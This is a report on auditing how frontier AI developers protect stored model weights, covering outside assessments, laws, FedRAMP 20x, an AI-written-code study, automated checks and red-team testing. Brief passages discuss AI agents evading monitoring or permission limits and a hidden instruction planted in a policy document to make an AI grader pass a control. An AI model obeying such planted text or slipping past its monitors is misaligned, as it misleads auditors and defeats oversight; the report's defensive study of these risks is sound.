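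Thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism more harshly. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the article's main point, that OpenAI controls much of what assessors see.

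The new terms are still better in one respect than those of an earlier pilot. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They also had not retested the production safeguards to verify OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting them.

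### How much of this concerns security controls

Very little of this work tests whether a thief could copy the weights. All four of OpenAI's assessments concern how models behave and whether its safeguards detect that behavior. At Anthropic, METR can report on "practices", which could include security. However, its two published reviews of the company's August risk report cover misalignment and automated research, according to METR's list of updates. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) already defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models.

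The exercises on agent monitoring come closest to a security audit. An AI agent that can reach the stored model weights is in some ways like an insider, so it matters whether the agent can act unnoticed. But a test of agents would not show whether a bribed administrator could copy the weights, or whether a criminal could reach them with a stolen laptop.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors start with agent monitoring, the security controls and permissions on internal agents, and model alignment. For agent permissions, assessors would check what restrictions apply to agents and whether agents can bypass them. For example, they could give an agent an ordinary research task and see whether its account can read checkpoints in the weight store that the task does not require.

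The paper lists the protection of model weights as a later extension, but its general proposals would suit that purpose well. Assessors would have access to live infrastructure, staff and documents, so they could compare the weight store's permission list with its read logs and ask the administrators about any unexpected account. One option is an unannounced visit, which would leave the company no time to remove such an account first.

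Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They say a developer that refuses a request for information should give the assessors its reasons, and that assessors should take serious unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body. These terms are stricter than Apollo's agreement, which lasts four months and restricts access in advance. A security audit would require one change to them, because a detailed public report on an unfixed vulnerability in the weight store would help a thief. The assessors could at first report only that a serious finding remained open, then describe the vulnerability publicly after a retest.

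### What laws and commitments require

Companies can end or narrow these arrangements because they are voluntary. Laws are harder to avoid, but the main ones leave most security decisions to the developer.

| Rule | Security standard | Who audits | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A goal the company defines, plus a list of measures | Outside evaluators for models; outside reviews are among the security measures | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
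| California's SB 53 | None named | No compulsory outside audit | The company's framework, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act | None named | No compulsory outside audit | The company's framework, with redactions |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Compliance with the law's duties, including a company framework | An independent third party every year, from 2028 | The company's framework |
| White House accord | "Safety controls", in OpenAI's description | An external auditor | OpenAI plans public reports |

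The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The third draft of the code, from March 2025, used RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final text, from July 2025, does not mention it. Instead, each company defines which attackers its security should stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. That goal is close to SL3, but the code does not include SL3's list of controls.

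The code does list some specific measures. For example, companies should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and review who can access the weights at least every six months. The engineer's account, created on 14 March, could have stayed open until September under that schedule. Companies may also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

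According to the wording quoted by Charnock and colleagues, the code's duty to use independent external evaluators applies to model evaluations. A signatory could therefore use excellent outside evaluators without any of them examining the systems that store its model weights. Signatories send their full framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator sees more than the public does.

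California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers. The framework must also describe how they take account of national and international standards, but developers choose which standards. A developer may redact the framework to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and comes into force on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

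Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", according to the wording quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Starting in 2028, these audits will cover compliance with the section of the law that includes the framework duty. The quoted clauses don't name a security catalogue, so much of what an auditor can test depends on what the company wrote in its own framework. A developer that promises only "appropriate access controls" faces an easier audit than one that promises to implement all 262 of RAND's SL3 controls, but it also commits to less protection. The law could therefore discourage companies from making specific promises unless customers or regulators object to vague ones.

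OpenAI announced its support for two California bills, which it described as covering the infrastructure for independent safety assessments (SB 813) and standards for AI auditors (AB 1405). Better auditor standards would help protect model weights only if the audits also covered the systems that store them.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord, which suggests it counts tests of model behaviour towards them.

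State laws may not last in their present form. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic would have overridden much of state law. If Congress passed a similar bill before 2028, it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

### Four ways to govern developers' security

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines how governments and industries enforce security outside AI. The researchers interviewed experts and studied seven American compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime works less well if it lacks any of four elements: a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards. They also described and rated four approaches for AI developers.

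| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government support | Low | Low | Low |

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would pass a law covering all high-risk developers, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would administer it. Government inspectors would visit in person, and government teams would try to break in. A developer that failed could have to stop operating. The case for this approach is strongest if theft by a foreign state could cause a catastrophe, because a regulator can demand expensive protection even when no customer asks for it. This approach would also cost developers the most and could slow their work.

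Federal authorisation would extend the FedRAMP scheme to AI developers. Outside assessors would audit any developer that wanted to sell to federal agencies, and the government could withdraw its approval. Developers that don't want federal business could stay out, which reduces both the burden and the coverage. As with FedRAMP now, the approval might not cover the training cluster.

An industry consortium could instead write the requirements, hire outside auditors and list certified companies in a public register. The rules might be more practical because developers know their own systems, and companies might take the rules more seriously because they helped write them. But members can leave. If the consortium required two-person approval and limits on outgoing data, it might lose the developers that most need those controls, so it has a reason to keep its requirements easy.

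In the fourth approach, developers choose their own security practices, and the government could help by sharing intelligence about attackers, giving developers access to government penetration tests and helping to vet their staff. Some of this help is hard to replace, because the SL5 Standard expresses doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough alone. This approach also avoids the burden of compulsory rules, but a company that neglects the security of its stored model weights faces no penalty unless customers or investors notice.

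The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has measured how many thefts each approach would prevent. Still, the main trade-off is believable, since it is hard to impose costly controls on developers who can leave the regime. The White House accord best fits the fourth approach, although it adds an external auditor. Illinois's rules are legally binding but let each company write much of the standard, so they would probably achieve less than the government-enforced regime that Mitch and colleagues rated highly.

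### Can an auditor become a route for theft?

Developers object that outside assessors would learn their secrets and might leak them or take them to a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' reporting in NDTV. The risk of secrets reaching a rival grows if one assessor works for several developers, as METR does, because the same people may see the secrets of competitors.

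An honest assessor can also lose information to a hacker. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show that attackers are already interested in evaluators, whose security budgets are probably much smaller than a frontier developer's.

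The risk assessors add depends on what they can reach. Giving six assessors access to the weights increases the number of people who can read them by 1.5% if 400 researchers already have access, but by 20% if the developer has cut access to 30 people. The objection is therefore most serious at a developer with good security.

An assessor can check who has read access to a model's weights without reading the weights. The assessor needs the permission list, the read logs and someone who can explain them, none of which would let a thief run the model. These records are still sensitive, because an attacker could use them to choose which employees to target. Tests of model behaviour often require much deeper access to the model, so an audit of security controls can be less dangerous than the assessments developers already allow.

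Working on site can reduce the risk further. During the 2026 pilot at OpenAI, staff accompanied the evaluators, who used OpenAI's own devices and never took them out of the building. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor. These measures protect files better than knowledge, because assessors can still remember a new training technique after they leave.

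Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" examines secrets that the buyer's managers may not see. Different auditors could also examine different parts of a developer, so no single person learns everything. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where the auditor can test the model without seeing it and the developer cannot see the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in production.

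All of these measures restrict what an auditor can carry away, while the agreements in use also restrict what the auditor can see or publish. A developer can exploit these restrictions, using a real concern about secrecy to hide a weak control. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer redact sensitive details but leave editorial control with the assessors, who should tell readers when a redaction affects the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing: if a company denies access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. For example, a developer that refused without a good reason to show its permission list could not expect a clean report on who can read the weights.

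## Automated compliance checks and what they miss

An automated compliance check is a program that compares a system's recorded state with a written rule and returns pass or fail. It can read the weight store's live permission list every night, while an assessor with access to the list may read it only once or twice a year.

### One check on the weight store

The program logs in to the storage service with an account that can read settings but not files, and requests the store's configuration through the API. It converts the response into structured data, with a name and a value for each setting. It then applies the rule and records the result, the time and the version of the rule, so an auditor can later see what it tested.

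This short rule requires encryption, no public access, logging, and no readers except those on an approved list (an allowlist):

```
rule weight_store(config, allowlist):
    problems = []
    if config.encryption is not ON:
        add "encryption not confirmed" to problems
    if config.public_access is not OFF:
        add "public access not ruled out" to problems
    if config.logging is not ON:
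        add "logging not confirmed" to problems
    if config.readers is missing:
        add "readers unknown" to problems
    else:
        for each reader in config.readers:
            if reader is not in allowlist:
                add "unexpected reader: " + reader to problems
    result = PASS if problems is empty, else FAIL
    record(time, config.store, rule_version, result, problems)
```

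Suppose the allowlist contains three service accounts: `training-job`, `model-loader` and `backup-job`. The night after an administrator adds the engineer's personal account, the program collects this configuration:

```
store:          checkpoints-main
encryption:     ON
public_access:  OFF
logging:        ON
readers:        training-job, model-loader, engineer-personal
```

The first three settings are fine, but `engineer-personal` is not on the allowlist, so the program records a failure:

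```
15 March, 02:00 | checkpoints-main | rule 3 | FAIL
unexpected reader: engineer-personal
```

The developer learns of the account within a day. The weekly reviews in the earlier example missed it because they used a list from the request system. A program that used the same list would have recorded a pass every night. An auditor should therefore ask where a check gets its data before asking how often it runs.

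The wording of the rule also matters. "Fail if logging is OFF" would pass a store that returned no value for logging. The rule above fails that store, which will cause some false alarms but won't hide a missing value.

### Writing controls for machines

A large developer needs many such rules and a way to connect them to the standard it claims to follow. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) provides standard file formats for control catalogues, baselines, security plans and assessment results. A developer could take AC-6(7), the control on reviewing privileges, from NIST's OSCAL catalogue and set the review interval to seven days in a second file. The security plan would describe how the developer carries out the review, and a results file would hold the findings. All the files use the same identifier for the control, so software can trace a failed check back to the requirement.

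OSCAL standardises how a developer records this information, but it doesn't ensure that the information is true or the settings are strict. A file that sets the interval to "every year" is as valid as one that sets a shorter interval. FedRAMP (2026) has published its own machine-readable formats for the packages that companies submit.

Policy as code means writing rules like the one above in a programming language and storing them with the developer's other software. The version history shows who changed a rule and when. If the engineer adds the personal account to the allowlist as well as to the store, the nightly check will pass, but an auditor who reads the history will see the change and can ask who approved it.

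Open Policy Agent is a general tool for running such rules. Configuration scanners such as Checkov and tfsec include ready-made rules for the code that sets up cloud systems, and they can block a bad change before it takes effect. They don't detect changes that an administrator makes directly in the storage software, as in the example, so the developer also has to check the live system.

NIST's IR 8011 reports, which began in 2017, describe the general method. An organisation specifies the desired state of its systems, records their actual state and treats each difference as a defect. For the weight store, the desired state includes the allowlist and the actual state includes the list of readers.

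### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP 20x, launched in March 2025, is the largest official attempt to replace written descriptions of controls with continuous machine evidence. Companies show that they meet Key Security Indicators, short statements of a security result. C1Secure (2026), which sells software for the scheme, counts 46 indicators in 10 themes. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires companies to use automation to manage all accounts, roles and groups securely. FedRAMP links it to several SP 800-53 controls, including AC-6(7).

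According to FedRAMP, the pilot rules required a company to write down pass and fail criteria for each indicator, the resources it would check, and the program and schedule it would use. The company therefore designed much of the test it had to pass. An independent assessor had to evaluate whether the automated checks were effective and complete and covered every listed resource.

| Stage | Dates | Published results |
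|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 pilot | April to September 2025 | 26 complete submissions, of which FedRAMP reviewed 13 during the phase |
| Phase 2 pilot | November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 qualifying submissions; first approvals on 6 March |
| Full scheme | Rules published June 2026 | Seven Class A certifications and one Class C by early November |

Submissions to the first pilot ranged from "extremely high quality implementations to those that are terribly confusing", according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. After the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) reported that reviews went faster when companies clearly defined what counted as a failure and assessors had reviewed the code behind the checks. Assessors liked the collaborative process but were unsure how deeply to test and how much to cover.

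FedRAMP concluded from the first pilot that the new approach improved confidence and overall security. However, neither recap includes an error rate for the automated checks, and FedRAMP has an interest in the success of its own scheme. Planting known faults in participants' systems and counting how many the checks found would provide stronger evidence.

The full scheme has four classes. Class A is a new entry level, while B, C and D roughly correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels. Perplexity, an AI search company, earned the first full Class C certification, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a pilot Class C certification, and some Anthropic products are among nearly 100 in the certification process. The final rules added assurance requirements that the pilot lacked, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity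 Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*, so the full and pilot Class C certifications are not equivalent.

The seven Class A certifications are weak evidence that automated checks work, because that class builds on an existing outside assessment, such as a SOC 2 Type II report. No one has a Class D certification under 20x yet, although FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a pilot in October. Rev5, the older route to approval, stays open until 11 June 2027, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*.

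FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) still requires an outside human assessor to examine every indicator at least once a year for Classes B to D. Assessors must look at the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just at documents or screenshots. Rev5 sets a lower minimum for some controls. For example, an assessor has to examine AC-6(7) only once every three years, though FedRAMP recommends covering every control in each assessment.

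Companies also have duties between these assessments. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes quarterly reports and a deadline as short as 15 minutes for notifying the government of some security incidents.

### What a program can decide

A program can test a control if the system records the relevant fact and someone has specified the right answer. Many controls have one part that a program can test and another that needs judgement. The table applies four FedRAMP indicators to model weights.

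| Indicator | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Generating inventories | Whether every store the cloud provider lists is in the inventory | Whether copies exist where the provider can't see them |
| Automating account management | Whether each account has an owner and an approval | Whether the owner's work still requires the weights |
| Restricting network traffic | Whether a limit on outgoing traffic is on | Whether the limit is low enough to stop a theft |
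| Reviewing executive support | Whether a review took place on time | Whether executives would pay for a costly control |

At least seven of the 46 indicators require companies to review the "effectiveness" of measures such as staff training, incident procedures or security spending. An automated check can confirm when a review took place, but not whether its conclusions were sensible.

Published figures for how much machines can check are rough. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the second pilot required automated validation for at least 70% of the indicators, which would be 33 of today's 46. But that threshold was a condition for entering the pilot and wasn't based on measurements of what programs can reliably test. FedRAMP also claims that automation can handle most of an assessment for "simple cloud-native services".

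A frontier developer's training cluster is more than a simple cloud service, because its security also depends on buildings, chip suppliers and staff. A configuration check won't show that someone has bribed an administrator. FedRAMP's indicators also leave out some controls that software could partly check. For example, none of its identity and access indicators is linked to AC-3(2), the control on two-person approval.

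### What automation adds to an audit

Automated checks improve audits most by increasing coverage. An auditor who samples access approvals will probably miss the one that lets in a thief, while a program can check every approval against the rule. FedRAMP still allows companies to check representative samples, but says many services with effective automation don't need sampling.

Checks can also run far more often than audits. In the second pilot, companies had to repeat checks on machines at least every seven days and checks on people and procedures at least every three months, according to FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*. Meridian Knowledge Solutions, which took part in the first pilot, describes nightly updates in its announcement, *Meridian LMS Now Listed on FedRAMP Marketplace with 20x Low Authorization*.

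Two auditors who run the same automated rule on the same configuration of a model-weight store will get the same result, so they can only disagree about whether the rule is strict enough. But a badly written rule repeats its error on every run, and a year of nightly passes can make it look reliable.

### An experiment with AI-written code

Software teams now have language models write some of the code that sets up storage, logins and databases. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on getting AI to write more secure code fifth in importance, two places above audit protocols. Vanta, which sells compliance software, tested AI-written code for these setup tasks in *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026).

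Vanta had three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) each write a tool for uploading files to Amazon's S3 storage, a login service, a database configuration, and a program that accepts documents along with people's names and email addresses. Each model did each task twice, once from a neutral request and once with an added sentence saying that the data was sensitive and that SOC 2 applied, for a total of 24 programs.

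SOC 2 has no official checklist for code, so Vanta wrote 12 to 15 yes-or-no items for each task before generating anything. It linked each item to a SOC 2 criterion. A simple scanner searched each program's text for patterns, and people then checked every failure it reported. Nobody ran the programs as part of the scoring.

| Task | Neutral request: Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | With the SOC 2 sentence |
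|---|---|---|
| Login service | 86%, 79%, 86% | 86%, 86%, 89% |
| Database configuration | 77%, 77%, 88% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Document upload | 50%, 50%, 75% | 92%, 100%, 100% |
| S3 upload tool | 47%, 47%, 50% | 87%, 93%, 100% |

The added sentence had a large effect on the two upload programs. Vanta's headline claim is a gain of 23 to 50 percentage points, but the gain for the login service was only zero to seven points. None of the six login services had a place to add multifactor authentication or a way to close accounts that were no longer needed. An organisation that used one of them to control access to its weight store would have to add a way to close accounts before it could properly remove the engineer's account.

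Vanta proposes that models include the controls that are a normal part of writing a given kind of program. Login services normally hash passwords (store them in a scrambled form), so the models did this unprompted. Extra S3 security settings require separate commands, and the upload tool works without them. Vanta developed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

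The low S3 scores also overstate the danger. Amazon has encrypted new S3 stores by default since January 2023 and blocked public access to them by default since April 2023, so a program that doesn't turn on these protections still gets them. Giving credit for both raises the two older models' scores from 47% to 60%.

Vanta also searched the code for dangerous practices. Its first list had four, such as storing a password in the program, and the scanner raised ten alarms on the first 16 programs, all of them false. Vanta then added five more practices and found three serious faults in the same files. One was a debugging tool that could let an outsider run code on the server. The other two were document downloads that required no login, one of them in a program that also listed every user's name and email address. The paper's summary attributes the three faults to three programs, but its detailed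 table places them in two.

The scanner also missed a fault in Opus 5's database configuration. Outside production, deleting the database would discard its data without a final backup. The scanner looked for the setting written as "true", but the program calculated the value from another setting, so the configuration passed.

Most of the scanner's errors were controls it wrongly failed. Across 216 judgements on the first 16 programs, it gave 157 passes, which human checking raised to 169. For example, it failed a backup period because the value was stored in a variable, even though the default was an acceptable 30 days. It also flagged code that blocked open network access, because the code included the address range it was blocking.

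The number of false passes is unknown because, for the first 16 programs, people rechecked the scanner's passes only where a second, AI-based grader disagreed. Vanta found the database fault because it rechecked the passes for Opus 5 as well. An auditor who followed up only the failures in the scanner's report would have missed it.

Each result in the table comes from a single program, so small differences between models mean little. The gains of several items on the upload tasks are more convincing, though they come from one wording of the SOC 2 sentence and one company's models. Vanta also built its scanner to be simple and did not test commercial products or tools such as Checkov, so the scanner's error rates don't apply to them. But any tool that reads only a program's text can misjudge a value that the program calculates.

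### Language models as assessors

Simple rules can't judge a policy document or tell whether an unusual program meets a control in another way, but a language model can read both. Vanta tested this on a small scale with the AI grader in its experiment. It removed the names of the models and all earlier scores, then asked separate instances of a model to grade the 16 programs by meaning instead of by matching text.

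The grader gave 172 passes, close to the 169 from human checking. It agreed with the scanner on 87.5% of items, and the scanner was stricter in 21 of the 27 disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.658.

The closeness of 172 to 169 is weaker evidence than it looks. The grader made errors in both directions, which partly cancel in the total. The human score was also not fully independent, because people rechecked the scanner's passes only where the grader disagreed, so nobody rechecked faulty items that both had passed.

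Overall accuracy would not show whether the model can find faults. About 78% of the items passed after human checking, so an assessor that passed everything would have been right about 78% of the time without finding any. A useful study would plant known faults and report how many the model missed, separately from how many sound controls it wrongly failed. It would also repeat each judgement, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

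If an audit uses a language model, a dishonest company could also cheat by hiding an instruction in a policy document that tells the model to mark the control as satisfied. A human assessor would probably find the instruction suspicious, but a model might follow it. For the weight store, a model would be most useful for finding documents and suggesting questions, with ordinary code comparing the permission list with the allowlist.

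### How a store can pass and still be open to theft

An automated check on model weight stores covers only the stores in the developer's inventory. If the inventory lists 12 stores and all 12 pass, the dashboard shows 100% compliance, even if a thirteenth store holds a backup that 40 engineers can read. The cloud provider's bills and the training job logs may reveal the missing store, but not a copy on an offline disk.

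A security setting can be in place without having its intended effect, so FedRAMP requires companies to show both that a measure exists and that it works. In its example, a company first confirms that its firewall rules exist and then that the firewall blocks traffic. In July 2026, FedRAMP explained that its messages about an emergency directive had systematically failed to reach cloud companies because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. A check that each company had listed an address would have missed this, so FedRAMP now sends test messages.

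An auditor could similarly test the weight store by trying to open a harmless test file from an account that is not on the allowlist, then opening it from an approved account and looking for the event in the log. If the event is missing, the logging setting is on but not working.

A scanner that searches code for a particular setting can miss it when the code calculates the value. For example, a developer might write code that turns public access off in production and on everywhere else. A scanner looking for "public access: ON" would find nothing. If someone then copied a real checkpoint into a test store, the weights would be public. Vanta recommends calculating all the values before applying a rule, which tools for infrastructure code can do. Reading the live configuration, as the weight-store rule does, also avoids the problem for settings already in effect.

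Accounts other than the three on the allowlist may be able to get the files through indirect permissions. In the earlier example, any researcher could get them through the job scheduler. NHI Mgmt Group's *FedRAMP 20x identity controls need machine readable proof* describes a similar problem that the security company Datadog found in Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys. Accounts with a certain management role could give themselves access and then read everything in the vault.

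A better program would start with the accounts that can read the store. It would then add every account that can act as one of them, join a group that has access, or change the permission list, and repeat this until it found no more. The developer could then compare the resulting accounts with its allowlist. The program would still need data on what each account can make other software do, which the permission settings may not record.

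The developer usually runs the checks and supplies the results, so it could run them on a correctly configured copy of the model-weight store or edit the output. The accusations against Delve concerned fabricated documents, and a short script could fabricate a year of passing nightly checks just as easily. A digital signature would show who signed a result and whether anyone had changed it since, but not whether it was true when the developer signed it. FedRAMP told assessors in its pilot to evaluate the integrity of the checks as well as their effectiveness. It is safest for the auditor to query the store directly, using an account that can read settings but not weights.

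An administrator could add an account, copy the weights and remove the account between scheduled checks. Copying two terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes. If the theft starts at a random time, the chance that a check detects the extra account is 33 minutes divided by the interval between checks.

| Interval between checks | Chance of seeing the account |
|---|---|
| One week | 0.3% |
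| One day | 2.3% |
| One hour | 55% |

An insider who knows the schedule could avoid even the hourly check. The developer can close this gap by running the rule every time someone changes the permission list, or by searching the log of changes for accounts that appeared only briefly. The log has to be somewhere the administrator can't edit it, and FedRAMP's indicators call for central, tamper-resistant logging. An auditor can test this by asking an administrator to add a dummy account, remove it a few minutes later and then try to delete both entries from the log.

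## Penetration tests and red teams

An automated check can confirm that the job scheduler has permission to read the weight store, but it can't determine whether an outsider could take over the scheduler and use that permission. To find out, a developer can have specialists attack its systems within agreed limits.

### Four kinds of test

In a vulnerability scan, a program checks the developer's machines against a list of known flaws. It might report that the storage software lacks a security update, but it doesn't try to break in.

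In a penetration test, specialists look for weaknesses in an agreed set of systems and exploit them to prove they are real. The developer often gives the testers documents and test accounts to save time.

A red-team exercise has a goal, such as copying a two-terabyte dummy file out of the weight store. The team chooses its own route, which might start with a deceptive email to a researcher and end at the job scheduler. Most of the security staff don't know about the exercise, so it also tests whether they notice an attack.

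In a joint exercise, or purple-teaming, the attackers work openly with the defenders. The attackers repeat a step while the defenders watch their alarms, and both sides adjust the alarms until they detect that step.

| Test | Aim | What the testers know | Typical time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | List known flaws | Which machines to scan | Hours | The scan covers every machine |
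| Penetration test | Find and prove weaknesses in chosen systems | Often a lot, including test accounts | Days or weeks | The testers find the serious weaknesses |
| Red-team exercise | Reach a goal unnoticed | What the imitated attacker would know | Months | The team reaches the goal, or the defenders stop it |
| Joint exercise | Improve detection and response | Both sides share what they know | Days | The defenders detect steps they missed before |

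A red team that gets in through one weakness has little reason to look for others, so a penetration test usually gives the developer a longer list of things to fix. Companies use the names loosely, and an "annual red-team exercise" may be a one-week penetration test of a website, so a reader should check the exercise's goal, its length and who knew about it.

### How banks do it

British financial regulators have used a red-team scheme called CBEST since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participants, divides it into four phases. The bank being tested first spends about six weeks agreeing the scope with the regulator and hiring threat intelligence specialists and penetration testers. The intelligence specialists then spend about ten weeks working out who might attack the bank and writing realistic scenarios. The testers carry out the scenarios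 over about 14 weeks, and the bank completes its plan for fixing the weaknesses in about four more. These estimates add up to 34 weeks, but the average project takes nine to twelve months.

Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test. If its members suspect that someone else has found out, they must tell the regulator immediately. The testers must also tell the regulator if the bank warns its defenders, removes vulnerable systems from the scope or presses for a favourable report. An AI developer could copy this method voluntarily, but without a regulator, the testers would have nobody outside the company to report such behaviour to.

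The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar scheme, TIBER-EU. Its tests use live production systems, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The active attack lasts at least twelve weeks, and a joint exercise must follow within ten weeks after the attack ends. In that exercise, attackers and defenders can discuss scenarios they could not test and other steps the attackers might have taken, according to the guidance on joint exercises in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025).

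TIBER-EU is not itself binding, but DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, has provided for such tests at selected firms since January 2025 (ECB, 2025). Those firms normally have to repeat the test at least every three years.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) describes the results of 13 assessments. The attackers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as poorly stored passwords, administrators with too many permissions, and weak separation between development and production systems. Some firms were also poor at detecting someone copying data out.

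The figure of 469 counts only successful steps, so it doesn't show how many teams reached their final goal or how often a step failed. The results are still a warning for AI developers, because important financial firms already face audits and close supervision.

### Matching the test to the attacker

If testers are much weaker than a state, their failed attack is only weak evidence that a state would also fail. Six testers working for 14 weeks put in about 1.6 person-years. By RAND's staffing figures, an OC4 operation takes about 60 times as much effort, and a three-year OC5 operation takes more than 1,800 times as much.

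Gekker and colleagues write that companies can generally buy red-teaming that matches OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though it is often expensive. No commercial service can fully simulate OC5. They therefore call for specifications of the red team's skills, size, budget, time and permitted tactics for each attacker class.

A developer can make up for part of the difference by giving the team what a stronger attacker would probably obtain. For OC5, Gekker and colleagues suggest insider credentials, network access that imitates the use of a zero-day, physical access, and detailed knowledge of the systems. A specification based on RAND's classes might look like this, although the exact values are only illustrative:

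| Attacker's resources | OC3 test | OC4 test | OC5 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and time | Specialists for several months | A longer test that starts inside the company network | A longer test that starts next to the weight store, with its designs and source code |
| Insider help | A senior researcher's account | A researcher's and an administrator's account | Help from several employees, including a defender |
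| Unknown vulnerabilities | Control of one machine, as if through a zero-day | Control of several machines | Control of any one component, including a supplier's |
| Physical access | Attempts to enter an office | Supervised entry to the data centre | Time alone with a server before delivery |

In the earlier example of a theft in three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the thief completed all three 34% of the time. A team that starts inside the network needs only two steps and succeeds 49% of the time. If it still fails, that is also reassuring about outsiders, who would have to break in first. If it succeeds, the developer learns that its internal defences are too weak, but not how likely an outsider is to get that far.

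The rules for testing banks also show why a specification has to list the permitted tactics. Under CBEST, testers are expected to consider malicious insiders and compromised suppliers, and they can use real user profiles and devices. But physical attacks may be out of scope, which would be a serious omission for a developer worried about state attackers.

Gekker and colleagues warn that companies often underfund red teams or forbid the tactics that matter. Such a company could still claim to comply with a vague specification. They also want deadlines for repairs, for example two weeks for an urgent flaw and four for a high-priority one, followed by a retest. The specification should cover weaknesses that the team noticed but couldn't exploit, because a stronger attacker might be able to exploit them.

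The experts at their workshop ranked these specifications second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Irregular sells red-teaming as well as audits, so it could also profit from this recommendation. However, some of the paper's proposals would favour a competitor. The paper argues that government teams with intelligence about real attackers can provide better assessments than commercial teams.

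### What a clean result shows

The formula for a clean sample of access approvals also applies to *n* failed attacks, if the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. With *p* now standing for an attacker's chance of stealing the weights in one attempt, the 95% upper bound is again:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

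| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Approximation 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not useful |
| 3 | 63% | Not useful |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Ten attempts without a theft are therefore compatible with a chance of up to 26% that a single attempt would succeed. A developer would need 14 such attempts to bring that bound down to 20%, the top of the range that RAND scores as 1. At CBEST's pace of 14 weeks per attack phase, running them consecutively would take almost four years. A bound of 5% would require 59 attempts and nearly 16 years.

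A single exercise may include several attempts, but they are rarely independent, because the same people use the same tools and tend to overlook the same weaknesses. Suppose one real attacker in five knows a technique that always works against the weight store, and the hired team doesn't know it. If the team failed 100 times, the formula would give an upper bound of 3% on the chance of theft, but the chance for a random real attacker would still be at least 20%.

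If ten different teams each had the same one-in-five chance of knowing the technique, at least one would know it about 89% of the time. Developers can therefore learn more by changing teams than by paying one team to try again, although teams with similar training may still share blind spots.

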